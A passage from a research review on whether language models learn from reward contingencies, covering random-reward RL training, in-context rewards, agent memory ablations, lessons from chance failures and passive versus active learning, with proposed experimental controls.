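Random rewards give correct responses an average advantage of zero, so the expected loss is the total advantage that accurate rewards would have given them. With 16 responses, the loss is 4 when 8 are correct and 1.75 when 14 are correct. The smaller loss may explain why random rewards disrupt a strong model less, but it doesn't explain why they would improve one, since the correct responses still have an average advantage of zero. The loss is also the same with 2 correct responses as with 14.

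Their experiments show that the effect isn't limited to Qwen. A Llama model trained on the outputs of a stronger reasoning model improved from 65.6% to 76.6% accuracy within 100 steps of unclipped training on random rewards, but training then became unstable and accuracy fell sharply. The model also improved with clipping. A smaller Qwen mathematics model did not achieve similar gains.

### Test questions seen in pretraining

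The original training data for Qwen2.5-Math-7B may have included the MATH-500 problems, which is known as contamination. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on unreliable rewards, reports that the model could complete 54.6% of the problems when given the first 60% of each one. Llama3.1-8B could complete only 3.8%. Further training might therefore help Qwen recall answers it has already seen.

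*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) tested this explanation with newly generated calculation problems. Correct rewards steadily improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B, while random and incorrect rewards left it near its original performance or produced small, unstable gains. The contamination account predicts this result, but the new problems were also of a different kind from those in MATH-500, so a habit that helped on MATH-500 might not have helped on them.

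The 2024 and 2025 editions of AIME, a competition for high-school students, offer a closer comparison. Shao and colleagues found that random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on the 2024 problems by 10.2 points, compared with 15.3 for correct rewards. On the 2025 problems, which appeared after the model's release, all rewards other than correct ones changed accuracy by between −0.4 and 4.5 points. Each edition has only 30 problems, so small differences mean little, but the results again suggest that random rewards mainly helped with familiar material.

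Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, looked for signs of recalled answers inside the model. They measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts a text better. As Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained on incorrect rewards, perplexity fell for the MATH-500 answers but rose for the full text of problem and answer. In Llama and OLMo, both rose. Copying internal activity from the trained Qwen model into the original one recovered much of the improvement in accuracy. The researchers traced the recall of answers mainly to layers 18 to 20, where scaling particular units could strengthen or suppress the effect.

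This is good evidence that something in those layers affects the answers, but weaker evidence that it is memory. Yan and colleagues counted a problem as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards, but better formatting or more code could also have changed the result. They also measured perplexity with incorrect rewards, which depend on the response, so the same process may not explain the gains from random rewards. On LiveMathBench, which they used as an uncontaminated test, the model improved slightly, and on the same problems whether the rewards were correct, incorrect or random. They attribute these gains to better formatting and to abilities the model already had.

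### The same responses and the same coin tosses

If the responses and rewards alone explained the gains, two models trained on the same responses and rewards should improve similarly. Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, using two checkpoints (saved versions) of OLMo-2, a seven-billion-parameter model. The first was saved at the end of pretraining, and the second shortly afterwards, when the model had also trained on five billion tokens of mid-training data, a more carefully selected mixture that included task-focused text.

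Each of the two checkpoints wrote a set of responses, and Mao and colleagues assigned random rewards to them. Both checkpoints then trained on both sets. This controls for more than yoking does, because the learners share the same responses as well as the same rewards. Mao and colleagues ran each combination of checkpoint and response set 16 times, with 500 updates per run, and tested the models on newly generated arithmetic problems.

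| Source of responses | Checkpoint trained | Starting accuracy | Best final accuracy | Mean gain (points) |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| End of pretraining | End of pretraining | 2.5% | 9.5% | 0.6 |
| End of pretraining | Mid-training | 13.5% | 80.0% | 4.5 |
| Mid-training | End of pretraining | 2.5% | 14.0% | 2.9 |
| Mid-training | Mid-training | 13.5% | 57.0% | 13.7 |

The later checkpoint improved more with both sets of responses. The accuracy of the rewarded responses cannot explain this, because it was the same for both learners. But the evidence is much weaker for the responses from the end of pretraining. The average gain there was 4.5 points, but the best run gained 66.5 and the other 15 averaged only about 0.4. With the mid-training responses, the average gain was still almost 12 points excluding the best run.

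Mao and colleagues also replaced the training questions with random tokens. When the prompt still included an instruction to solve a maths problem, the best of 32 runs raised a mid-training checkpoint's accuracy from 20.5% to 68.5%. When the whole prompt was random, accuracy stayed between 14.5% and 23%. Random rewards could therefore improve arithmetic even without a problem to solve, as long as the prompt led the model to produce the right kind of response.

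Memorizing the test questions cannot explain gains on newly generated problems, but familiarity with similar problems could, since the later checkpoint had trained on task-focused text. When twelve mid-training checkpoints trained on random rewards for their own responses, their average changes ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to a gain of 26.8, and only three gained more than 10. The starting model clearly affects the result, but more training beforehand did not reliably make random rewards more useful.

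### Where the explanations conflict

Several of these explanations can be true together. Clipping may be one reason that training strengthens common behaviour. Writing code and recalling memorised answers are examples of behaviour that it might strengthen. Whether this helps depends on the model and the test. For instance, *Mirage or Method?* (2025) found that spurious rewards helped a Llama model on only two kinds of logic task, even though the model almost never wrote code for them.

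The studies conflict mainly over clipping. Shao and colleagues found no reliable gain without it, while Chen and colleagues found that removing it often helped. The first version of *Spurious Rewards* left the exact mechanism to future work, but the 2026 conference version presents clipping as the explanation. The claim that contamination explains every gain also conflicts with the other accounts, because OLMo-2 improved on new problems. Contamination remains a plausible explanation for much of Qwen's improvement on MATH-500. *Checking the Checkers* considers the question open, partly because the studies used different prompts, models and clipping settings.

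### What a random-reward arm can prove

A random-reward arm is useful whichever explanation is right. Mao and colleagues prove that replacing the answer key with any other key doesn't change the distribution of possible training runs, provided the rewards are independent of everything that came before them and nothing else in training uses the correct answers. Qwen2.5-Math-7B's 21.4-point gain therefore cannot have come from information in the rewards about which of its responses were correct.

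The model gained 21.4 points from rewards that ignored its output, so a gain of that size in the ground-truth arm is no evidence that it learned from the consequences of its answers. The ground-truth arm gained 29.1 points, and the comparison supports only the remaining 7.7 as a benefit of rewards that depended on correctness. The model may still have reached part of the shared 21.4-point gain in a different way in the ground-truth arm. With correct rewards, it at first wrote more code, then gradually wrote less as its solutions in ordinary language improved.

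Even those 7.7 points could come partly from practice, because a model rewarded for correct answers writes more of them. Researchers would need a control like Schulz's matched clones to separate the effect of practice from the effect of the rewards.

The two arms also differ in which problems affect training. With correct rewards, a group of 16 responses contributes nothing if all are right or all are wrong. With coin tosses, only about one group in 33,000 has identical rewards, so the model also trains on problems that are too easy or too hard to contribute in the other arm. Shuffling the correct rewards among the 16 responses to each prompt would be a better control, because it would keep the number of rewards in each group and remove only their connection to individual responses.

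However, correct rewards usually do better than random ones, often by far more than 7.7 points. When OLMo-2 trained on its own responses at the end of pretraining, correct rewards raised its accuracy by an average of 79.5 points and random rewards by 4.3. About 75 points therefore depended on which responses received rewards. Some of that difference could still reflect practice, but the comparison with random rewards is much stronger evidence of learning from consequences here than it is for Qwen on MATH-500.

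The variation between models is another reason to include the arm, and the conference version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends such baselines as a diagnostic control. A result from one model may not apply even to a slightly later version. One version of OLMo-2 gained an average of 4.3 points from random rewards, while a version trained on only five billion more tokens gained 26.8.

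## Rewards and lessons kept in the context window

A model can also use rewards without any training if its prompt contains its past attempts and their scores. Researchers call this in-context reinforcement learning when later attempts improve as the record grows. A reward in the prompt matters only if the model takes it into account when writing its next answer, whereas in a reward-weighted update the reward's effect is built in.

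### Scores beside earlier attempts

Song, Moeini and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Is Enough*, argued that language models can learn from rewards in their context window without special training. One of their tests was Game of 24, in which a player combines four numbers with basic arithmetic to make 24. After each attempt, their software added the attempt and its reward scores to the prompt and told the model to try again. It alternated between telling the model to produce something completely different from every earlier attempt and telling it to produce an attempt with a higher reward.

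GPT-4.1 solved 90% of 100 problems at least once within 50 attempts. When the attempts were independent and a checker picked out any correct answer, it solved 49%, so the extra attempts alone cannot explain the result. With Self-Refine, in which the model criticises and revises its own answers, it solved 47%.

GPT-4.1 itself scored this game, rating after each step whether 24 was still reachable. These ratings depend on the output, but they resemble a critic's comments more than a test result because they indicate where an attempt went wrong. In ScienceWorld, a text simulation of school science experiments, the simulator awarded the points. GPT-4.1 mini's best score per task averaged 88 out of 100 with the record of attempts and rewards in its context, 83 with Self-Refine and 75 with independent attempts.

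To find out whether the rewards mattered, Song and colleagues set every reward to zero in one version. In another, they left out the rewards and only asked the model for a different answer each time. They report that performance dropped without the real rewards, and that asking only for variety did significantly worse than the full method.

Both versions change more than the connection between attempts and scores. Giving every attempt a score of zero is false information, and a model that acted on it would abandon even a nearly correct approach. The other version removed the instruction to aim for a higher reward along with the rewards. Swapping the scores among the attempts would be a cleaner control, as it is in training.

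Another test used 30 papers published after GPT-4.1 mini's training data ended. The model received only a paper's title and had to write the abstract. Its reward was the share of the real abstract's wording that appeared in the model's version. After 200 rounds, this share reached 0.59, compared with 0.44 for the best of 1,024 independent attempts, 0.45 for Self-Refine and 0.46 for Reflexion, which adds written lessons to the prompt.

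The model could not have remembered these abstracts, but it could have raised its score without learning anything about a particular paper. The measure doesn't penalise extra words, so an abstract that is longer or mentions more possible topics will usually match more of the original. Repeated requests for a different answer or a higher reward could encourage such abstracts even if the scores were random. Song and colleagues describe no arm with zero or random scores for this task. Such an arm would be especially useful here because a model cannot tell from its own attempt how closely it matches a text it has never seen, so only the score can guide it towards that text.

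They also looked for traces of the rewards inside Qwen3-32B. They labelled earlier pieces of creative writing with random scores of 1 or 10 and measured how strongly each attention head, a component that draws on earlier text, attended to each piece. Attention correlated significantly with the score in 597 of 2,048 heads, compared with about 102 expected by chance. The quality of the writing cannot explain this, because the scores were random. The scores therefore affect the model's attention, but that doesn't mean the model uses them to write better.

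### The same attempts with false rewards

Kwon, Koh and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?*, changed the rewards in a way that Song and colleagues had not. Their main experiment tested Qwen-3.5-9B, a nine-billion-parameter model, on 40 tasks each from ScienceWorld and two sets of short Python problems, HumanEval+ and MBPP+. For the Python problems, the reward was the share of tests that the model's program passed. The model tried each Python problem 50 times, with up to ten earlier attempts in its prompt, and each ScienceWorld task ten times.

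The rewards beside the attempts were true, flipped, random or absent. Flipped rewards labelled the best attempts as the worst, and random rewards came from the range of rewards the model had earned. A fifth condition had no memory.

All four kinds of memory clearly beat no memory. Random and absent rewards did about as well as true ones. Flipped rewards did slightly worse than true ones on the Python problems, but their scores were still closer to those with true rewards than to those without memory.

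The estimates are imprecise, however. On HumanEval+, the final score with true rewards was 3.7 points higher than without rewards, with a 95% interval from −5.6 to 13.0. On MBPP+, it was 2.8 points higher than with random rewards, with an interval from −4.2 to 9.8. The results show no clear benefit from accurate rewards, but they do not rule out a benefit of around ten points.

The prompts also came to contain different attempts, because a model that sees different rewards may write different programs, which then enter its memory. Kwon and colleagues removed this difference in a second experiment by collecting five attempts at each problem in advance and using the same five in every condition. They tested six models on 30 problems from each Python set and sorted the resulting 360 model-problem pairs into three categories.

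| Category | Result with true rewards | Pairs |
|---|---|---:|
| No improvement | Worse than no memory | 213 |
| Reward-agnostic | Better than no memory, but not better than both random and flipped rewards | 133 |
| Reward-sensitive | Better than no memory, random rewards and flipped rewards | 14 |

Rewards may have mattered in more than 14 of the 360 cases, because the categories can miss the effect of flipping them. Suppose a model solves a problem 20% of the time without memory, 100% of the time with true or random rewards, and 40% of the time with flipped rewards. Flipping the rewards lowers its success rate by 60 percentage points, but the pair still counts as reward-agnostic because the model does equally well with true and random rewards.

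Ties seem to have been common. Kwon and colleagues set no minimum difference in score, so chance can put a pair in any category. If the rewards made no difference and scores never tied, true rewards would still score higher than both random and flipped ones by luck in at least 49 (a third) of the 147 pairs that improved. They did so in only 14. Unless accurate rewards made the answers worse, many of the 147 pairs must have had tied scores, probably because the model solved the problem every time in more than one condition. Those pairs can't be used to tell whether rewards help on problems where the model could still improve. Some of the 14 may also be due to luck.

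A tie between true rewards and no memory doesn't fit any of the definitions. But the three counts add up to 360, so any ties must have been counted in one of them, most likely "no improvement". Some of the 213 pairs may be problems that a model always or never solved, with or without memory. The models also differed widely, with GPT-5-mini improving on 39 of its 60 problems and Llama-3.1-8B on 10.

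When Kwon and colleagues applied the same categories to the first experiment, in which memory accumulated, half of the improvements on MBPP+ were reward-sensitive. This may be because a slight preference for better attempts builds up as each good attempt enters the prompt and influences the next. It may also be noise, since luck alone can produce a large share. The average scores and their intervals are more informative than either set of counts.

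### Copying attempts

Kwon and colleagues also measured how often Qwen-3.5-9B repeated the attempts in its prompt. If $M$ is a memory of ten attempts, $\tau$ is one of them, $q$ is the problem and $m$ is the instruction, the effect of showing that attempt is

$$\Delta_{\text{LOO}}(\tau)=\log\pi_\theta(\tau\mid q,m,M)-\log\pi_\theta(\tau\mid q,m,M\setminus\{\tau\}),$$

averaged over the attempt's tokens. The second term is for the same prompt with that attempt left out. A value of 0.416 means that showing the attempt made each of its tokens about 1.5 times as probable on average. They also sampled new answers and counted those whose code had the same structure as the attempt. The table gives the results for the lowest-scoring and highest-scoring attempts in the memory.

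| Prompt | Effect of showing the worst attempt | Effect of showing the best attempt | Answers repeating the worst | Answers repeating the best |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Problem only | – | – | 0.7% | 1.1% |
| Attempts without rewards | 0.416 | 0.162 | 3.1% | 1.8% |
| Attempts with true rewards | 0.360 | 0.173 | 2.5% | 3.0% |
| That attempt's reward flipped | 0.474 | 0.145 | 3.0% | 1.6% |

Showing the model the true rewards made it repeat the best attempt more often and the worst one less often. But it still repeated the worst attempt more often than it would have without seeing it. Labelling every attempt a failure reduced the share of answers that repeated anything in the memory only from 30.5% to about 27%, and telling the model not to imitate the failures left that share at about 30%.

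Kwon and colleagues put the effect of a reward at about 14% of the effect of showing an attempt. The reward's influence was modest, but the proportion depends on which results are compared. The 14% comes from comparing a flipped reward with no reward for the worst attempt, (0.474 − 0.416)/0.416. Comparing a flipped reward with the true one gives (0.474 − 0.360)/0.416, or 27%. Showing the best attempt raised the rate at which the model repeated it by 0.7 points, and adding its true reward raised the rate by another 1.2. These rates are low and somewhat uncertain, and the paper's fuller results give 2.4% instead of 1.6% for the best attempt with its reward flipped.

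The order of the attempts had a larger effect. Moving the best attempt to the end of the memory, without changing the attempt or its reward, raised the rate at which the model repeated it from 3.0% to 13.2%. An experimenter comparing two kinds of reward should therefore either use the same order in both conditions or randomise it in both.

### Why the two results differ

Song and colleagues found that rewards helped in ScienceWorld, while Kwon and colleagues found no clear effect there. Differences in their methods may explain the conflict. Song and colleagues used GPT-4.1 mini, which may use rewards better than Qwen-3.5-9B, the model Kwon and colleagues used. Song and colleagues also compared the best score so far, which benefits from occasional successes, while Kwon and colleagues compared the average score in each round. Finally, Song and colleagues tested the effect of rewards by setting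 them all to zero, which could do harm that leaving them out, as Kwon and colleagues did, does not.

The form of the reward matters too. Kwon and colleagues replaced the ScienceWorld scores with four labels, from "failure" to "success". The model did worse with flipped labels than with true ones, a difference they could not detect when the rewards were numbers. A model that responds weakly to a numeric reward may therefore be failing to interpret the scale, and may still respond to the same outcome in plainer language.

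Rewards may also add little when a model can judge an attempt without them, as a capable model often can with a short Python program. Kwon and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell whether the model failed to understand the rewards or relied on its own preference among the attempts. A task with arbitrary outcomes, such as a button that works only in some rooms, would separate these explanations, because the model could not tell from the attempt alone whether it had succeeded.

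Kwon and colleagues' conclusions apply to prompts with raw attempts and rewards. The six models included open ones with four to nine billion parameters and mid-range commercial ones, but none is known to have more than 100 billion. The researchers don't rule out stronger effects in larger models, with other prompts, or in models trained specifically to learn from rewards in context.

An agent can learn from outcomes even if its model ignores the scores. On the Python problems, choosing the highest-scoring attempts for the prompt led to better results than choosing the lowest-scoring ones. The software uses the scores to choose the attempts, and the model only has to imitate them. Flipping the scores before this selection would detect this kind of learning, but flipping them in the prompt would not, because the software would already have used the true scores.

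### Emptied, shuffled and corrupted memories

Many agents store experience from earlier tasks and retrieve some of it for each new task. In *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether four such systems use what they retrieve. They distinguished raw experience, the step-by-step record of a successful attempt at a similar task, from condensed experience, such as a written lesson.

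The researchers emptied the raw records, shuffled their steps or replaced them with records from unrelated tasks. They also emptied the lessons, corrupted some of their words, replaced them with irrelevant statements or filled them with meaningless symbols. When they emptied a record or lesson, they kept its heading, which separates the effect of the content from the effect of a heading such as "Here are some examples".

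The agents relied much more on raw records than on lessons. One of the systems, G-Memory, gives several cooperating agents a shared memory. When it ran on the model Qwen3-235B-A22B in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores, it succeeded on 78.4% of tasks. Replacing one set of raw records with irrelevant ones reduced this to 47.8%, while replacing the lessons with meaningless symbols reduced it only to 77.6%.

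ReasoningBank stores only lessons. Removing them lowered success on all four groups of web tasks, but corrupting them or replacing them with irrelevant text or symbols made little difference. Much of the benefit may therefore have come from having a block of text in the prompt, just as placeholder Latin raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy in mathematics. A comparison between memory and no memory alone would not have shown whether the agent was using its lessons.

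These interventions test whether an agent depends on its memory, not whether it learns from outcomes. The raw records came from successful attempts, and none of the interventions changed that selection by outcome. Another arm could store attempts at the same tasks whether or not they succeeded, with the same headings and about the same amount of text. If the agents did equally well with these records, they would be benefiting from examples of how to approach the task rather than from knowing what had worked.

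### Two results from shuffling

Shuffling the records had no clear effect in one study but lowered performance in the other. In ScienceWorld, Kwon and colleagues found average scores of −42.2 with intact records and −38.6 with shuffled ones, a difference well within the variation between samples. (Scores can be negative because the simulator heavily penalises some mistakes.) In ALFWorld, Zhao and colleagues found that shuffling the records agents had collected during operation reduced GPT-5.2's success rate from 75.4% to 47.0%.

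Kwon and colleagues kept the first and last actions in place and shuffled the steps between them, whereas Zhao and colleagues could move any line. In their example, the observation that the answer is correct comes before any of the searches that led to it. This makes it much harder to work out which action had which result.

The memories also had different uses. Kwon and colleagues' model repeated the same task, so it could pick useful actions out of a list in almost any order. The ALFWorld agents retrieved records of similar tasks with other objects and rooms. From these, they could reuse mainly the procedure, such as finding an object before heating it, and shuffling destroys that.

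It is also unclear whether the intact ScienceWorld records helped. The score with records from a different task was −43.0, almost the same as with the model's own history, and the comparison included no score without memory. If the intact records didn't help, shuffling them couldn't have removed a benefit. On MBPP+, the average reward was 0.245 with the history, 0.243 with a shuffled history and 0.122 with attempts at another problem. Without a no-memory score here either, it is unclear whether attempts at the same problem helped or attempts at another problem did harm.

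Zhao and colleagues' results on question answering show how this can happen. On one set of 100 questions, Qwen3-32B answered 62 correctly with its normal memory, 63 with shuffled records and 65 with empty ones. The model evidently didn't need the records, so we can't tell from its score with shuffled records how it reads them.

A drop in score after shuffling doesn't prove that the intact records helped either. In G-Memory, emptying the same kind of record lowered Qwen3-235B-A22B's score by only 6.8 points, while shuffling it lowered GPT-5.2's by 28.4. These are different models, but the gap suggests that a scrambled record might mislead an agent. An experiment that damages memories therefore also needs to test the same model with empty memories, much as a yoked experiment needs an untreated group.

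### A lesson from bad luck

The lessons in these experiments came from whatever had happened to the agents. In *Lessons from Luck*, Nakayashiki (2026) instead assigned the outcomes and tested whether a lesson from a chance failure would lead a model to make a worse choice. He registered the design and analysis before collecting the main data.

Each of 256 invented tasks had two tools and a log of their past results. In one example, the first tool had succeeded in 202 of its last 240 runs and the second in 145 of 240. One more failure would lower the first tool's success rate only from 84.2% to 83.8%, so it would still be a much better choice than the second.

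A script chose the tool for the previous run, and the experiment assigned that run a success or a temporary failure. A model then read an account of the run and wrote a lesson, following ReasoningBank's instructions. A fresh session of the same model was given the log, that run's result and one note, and chose which tool to use first. The note was the lesson from that run, the lesson from an otherwise identical run with the opposite outcome, or an irrelevant fact. The table shows how often the fresh session chose the worse tool, averaged over 11 models.

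| Previous run | Lesson from that run | Lesson from the opposite outcome | Irrelevant note |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Better tool succeeded | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| Better tool failed | 11.6% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| Worse tool succeeded | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| Worse tool failed | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.1% |

After the better tool failed by chance, the lesson from that failure led to the worse tool in 11.6% of cases, compared with 0.4% for an irrelevant note. Part of such a difference could come from the kind of note, whatever the outcome, or from the reported failure, whatever the note. The main measure therefore compares the effect of the outcome with and without a lesson:

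$$(11.6-0.1)-(0.4-0.1)=11.2\text{ percentage points}.$$

The 95% interval runs from 9.7 to 12.6 points.

The lesson had this effect only together with the reported failure. When the fresh session's context contained the same lesson but reported that the better tool had succeeded, the model chose the worse tool in only 0.2% of cases. The lesson might have worked through its advice or by mentioning the failure a second time. To distinguish these explanations, Nakayashiki suggests using a note that restates the failure without giving advice.

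Switching tools was not always a clear mistake. In half of the tasks, the log included a note that failures were independent, one-off events, and the effect was 4.2 points. The effect was 18.1 points in the other half, but without that note, a recent failure could mean that the tool had broken, which would be a reason to avoid it. The average of 11.2 points therefore overstates how often the lessons caused a definite error. The two halves also used different tasks, so the difference between them is not an exact measure of how much the note mattered.

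Lucky successes had almost no effect. After the worse tool succeeded, models chose it in 0.4% of cases when given the resulting lesson and 0.3% when given an irrelevant note. The corresponding interaction was 0.2 points, with an interval from −0.1 to 0.5. One reason may be that the other tool still had a clearly better record in the log. Another may be ReasoningBank's instructions, which after a failure tell the model to work out why the attempt failed and how to prevent it, as if it must have made a mistake. The scripts also gave a reason for choosing the better tool but none for choosing the worse one.

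Nakayashiki tested instructions that used the same wording after successes and failures and allowed the model to say that nothing needed to change. These instructions lowered the rate of worse choices after a chance failure from 11.6% to 3.1%. However, none of the failures in the experiment indicated a real fault. The new wording might also prevent a model from recording a useful warning when a tool has broken.

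Results varied widely around the average. Qwen 3.8 Max chose the worse tool in 39.1% of cases after reading the lesson from a chance failure, while Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol never did. Each model read only its own lessons, so these results don't show whether the models that did worse wrote bad advice or followed it too readily. In three printed examples of lessons that misled a model, the advice was to switch tools after an error during a run, but the model, in a fresh session, applied it to its first choice in the next run.

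These effects may be compatible with Zhao and colleagues' finding that corrupting ReasoningBank's lessons made little difference. Nakayashiki's lessons concerned the choice the model was about to make, which had only two options, whereas the web tasks could take 30 steps and the lessons came from other tasks. Lessons can also help on some tasks and do harm on others, which leaves the overall success rate almost unchanged. In one of Zhao and colleagues' examples, an agent had to find the refund for a cancelled order. It gave the wrong amount when it had a stored lesson that advised against opening an order whose total was already visible. Without the lesson, it opened the order and found the right amount.

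### Responding to an outcome and learning its cause

A model can respond to an outcome without learning what its output caused. In Nakayashiki's experiment, the failure appeared in the prompt and changed both the lesson and the next choice, but according to the log, the new choice was less likely to succeed. Swapping the outcome showed that the outcome influenced the model, but not that the model had learned which tool worked better.

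The latest outcome also gives little information about the contingency. In the example log, the tools' success rates differ by about 24 percentage points, and one more failure barely changes this. A model that considers the whole log may rightly ignore the latest result, so flipping that result might not change its choice even if it understands the difference between the tools. Claude Opus 5.5, for example, described a single failure as "expected variance" in one of its lessons.

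A better test would change how outcomes depend on actions while keeping the number of successes and the latest outcome the same. For example, an experimenter could write three prompts, each with ten past runs of tool A and ten of tool B.

| Prompt | Successes with A | Successes with B | ΔP for A |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| First | 8 of 10 | 2 of 10 | .6 |
| Second | 5 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 0 |
| Third | 2 of 10 | 8 of 10 | −.6 |

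Each prompt contains ten successes and could end with a failure of tool A. A model that reacts only to the latest outcome would then avoid A in all three prompts. A model that copies whichever tool it has seen most often would favor neither tool. Only a model that uses the difference in success rates would prefer A in the first prompt and B in the third. The experimenter should swap the tools' names in half of the prompts, in case the model favors one name.

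The prompts should also state that the tool for each run was assigned at random, since a careful model might otherwise account for the possibility that one tool had harder jobs.

This test would show whether a model can learn the effects of an action from a record, but the model need not have taken any of the recorded actions itself. In Nakayashiki's experiment, too, a script, not the model, chose the tool for the run from which the model drew its lesson.

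## Does it matter who produced the output?

Yoking can confound whether outcomes depend on outputs with whether the learner produced those outputs. A coding agent, for example, could learn from any of four kinds of record, one for each combination of these two factors.

| | Results belong to these patches | Results belong to other patches |
|---|---|---|
| The agent wrote the patches | Its own patches with their test results | Its own patches with another agent's test results |
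| Another agent wrote the patches | The other agent's patches with their test results | The other agent's patches with shuffled test results |

Comparing the columns tests the effect of contingency, and comparing the rows tests the effect of authorship. Schulz's first experiment compared the two cells in the top row, and his fixed-answer experiment compared the two in the bottom row. If an agent learns more from the top-left record than from the bottom-right one, either contingency or authorship could be the reason.

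### Kittens and game players

In 1963, the psychologists Richard Held and Alan Hein raised kittens in pairs. In each pair, one kitten walked and its movements carried the other, so both saw much the same things. As Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021) recount in *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, only the kitten that walked developed adequate vision. But the carried kitten differed from the walking one in two ways. It didn't produce the movements that changed its view, and any movements it made had no effect on that view.

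Ostrovski and colleagues trained two neural networks on the same Atari video game, changing only which one acts. The active agent plays, and both agents train on the record of its play, with the same moves and rewards in the same order. The passive agent plays only in tests and never trains on those games. Every reward in the record followed from the move recorded with it, so the contingency between moves and rewards is intact for both agents.

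Across 57 games, the passive agents generally failed to learn adequately from data that was enough for the active agents. After 100 million steps, the two agents in a pair ranked different moves highest in more than 75% of situations on average.

Each agent's network estimates the future reward for every available move, and the agent nearly always makes the move with the highest estimate. The record therefore contains many examples of the moves that the active agent prefers and few of the others. If the active agent overrates a neglected move, it tries the move, scores badly and corrects the estimate, but the record contains little to correct the same error in the passive agent.

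Suppose moving left is worth 10 points and moving right is worth 2, and the active agent moves left 99% of the time. A passive agent that values left at 10 and right at 11 has an average error of only 0.09 points over the active agent's moves. But when tested, it moves right every time and earns 2 points instead of 10.

Several variations support this account. When the active agent made more random moves, the passive agent did better relative to it. Randomness in the game itself, which doesn't add new moves to the record, made no substantial difference. Extra training on the same record made the passive agent worse, so it wasn't simply learning too slowly. Training the passive agent towards the active agent's numerical targets stopped the overestimation but closed little of the gap in performance, so inflated estimates are not the whole problem.

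In the *forked* variant, the researchers trained one agent, copied it, and froze the original. The original kept playing, and the copy trained on the record of that play. At first the copy would have played exactly as the original did, so the record matched its own behavior. Its performance still collapsed quickly in all but the easiest games. Training changed the copy's estimates, but the record still came from the old way of playing, so the copy's new mistakes didn't appear in it.

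The gap shrank substantially when 10–20% of the passive agent's training data came from its own games, and disappeared when half did. The agent probably benefited from seeing the results of its own mistakes. Another player who made the same mistakes would have provided the same information.

*An Empirical Study of Implicit Regularization in Deep Offline RL* (2022) also found that passive agents tended to do worse than active ones with the same design and data. It suggests that Q-learning, the learning method used, is not efficient enough to extract complex behaviour from the active agent's record. If so, the failure is partly due to the method, and other passive learners might not share it.

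### Learning to experiment by imitation

Language models learn mostly from text that people wrote. In *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) asked whether a passive learner could learn how to find out what its actions cause. They trained a network to imitate an expert in an artificial world with five variables, A to E, which influence one another in a new pattern in every episode. The expert sets each variable in turn and observes what changes. It then receives a goal, such as making E as large as possible, and chooses the best intervention.

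In every training episode, D had no influence on E, direct or indirect. The researchers then let the network act for itself in worlds where D strongly influenced E. It earned close to the best possible reward, and its choices were closer to the optimal strategy than those of simple rules such as repeating whichever action had produced the highest value of E. The network could not have copied the link between D and E from the expert, so it must have found that link through its own experiments. In a version with ten variables, five of them relevant, it also learned to experiment on combinations that the training data never included.

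Lampinen and colleagues explain that this is possible because setting every variable in turn is a fixed routine, which a learner can copy without knowing how a particular world works. Once the learner has followed the routine, its observations contain the information it needs to identify the causes. They also report that Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model trained only to predict text, could generalize such strategies from a few examples in its prompt that included explanations and reasoning.

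The Atari result doesn't contradict this, because Lampinen's expert tried every relevant variable, whereas the active Atari agent mostly repeated the moves it already preferred. Lampinen's network also learned by imitation which action to take, so it didn't have to estimate the value of actions missing from the record. When Ostrovski and colleagues trained the passive Atari agent to match the active agent's value estimates for *all* moves, the gap between the two agents shrank greatly and closed in some games.

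In further tests, the passively trained network still needed interventions, not just observations, to succeed in a new world. But a record of someone else's interventions in that world would contain the same information as a record of the network's own.

### Two identical prompts

For a language model with frozen weights, this point becomes a general argument.

1. The weights, the prompt and the sampling settings determine the probability of every possible response.
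2. The author of a passage affects these probabilities only by affecting what the prompt contains.
3. Two identical prompts therefore produce identical response probabilities, even if the model wrote a passage in one and a stranger typed the same passage into the other.
4. If a model responds differently to its own output than to someone else's, the prompts must differ.

The argument is about probabilities, so two individual responses can still differ by chance or because of rounding in the hardware. "Prompt" has to mean everything the model receives, including files that the surrounding software loads.

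A model keeps intermediate calculations from the text it has just written, but in a standard transformer, the design behind most language models, these depend only on the weights and the preceding text. Processing the same text from scratch therefore reproduces them, apart from rounding differences, no matter who wrote it. The random draw that selected a word has no further effect once the word is in the text.

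Authorship can still matter in three ways. First, labels can attribute a passage to the model, either in words such as "you played" or through the markers that separate speakers in a chat. Second, the text can match the model's habits, because a model usually writes text to which it assigns high probability, and other authors write differently. Third, the model may have written hidden reasoning before its visible answer. If that reasoning stays in the original session and a researcher copies only the answer into a new one, the two sessions contain different text.

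A researcher cannot test the effect of authorship by replaying a complete transcript to a fresh copy of the model, because the copy's response probabilities have to be the same as the original's. Such a replay is useful mainly as a check, since a reliable difference would show that the transcript is incomplete.

A model's actions still matter because they determine which outcomes enter the record. A model that never tries tool B will have no results for tool B. But once the record exists, an identical model that took none of the actions can learn just as much from it.

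### The same training text

A similar argument applies to weights. An update depends on the current weights, the training text, the rewards, the state of the optimizer and any random choices in the procedure. If all of these are the same, two copies finish with the same weights regardless of who wrote the text. (Some rules, including GRPO, also use the probability that the author gave to each token, so that has to be the same too.)

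In practice, different authors write different text, which changes the average update. Suppose again that A and B are the only two answers. Let $p$ be the learner's probability of answering A and $q$ the probability that the author of the training data does. If the baseline is the average reward in that data, the average REINFORCE update is

$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta z]=\alpha\,q(1-q)\,\Delta P.$$

When a learner writes its own answers, $q=p$ and the earlier formula applies. If it answers A 99% of the time, $q(1-q)$ is about .01 and its steps are tiny. If someone else writes the answers and gives both equally often, $q(1-q)$ is .25, so the learner can learn a contingency about 25 times as fast.

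They can also teach the author's habits. If every answer receives a reward of 1 and there is no baseline, the average update is

$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta z]=\alpha(q-p).$$

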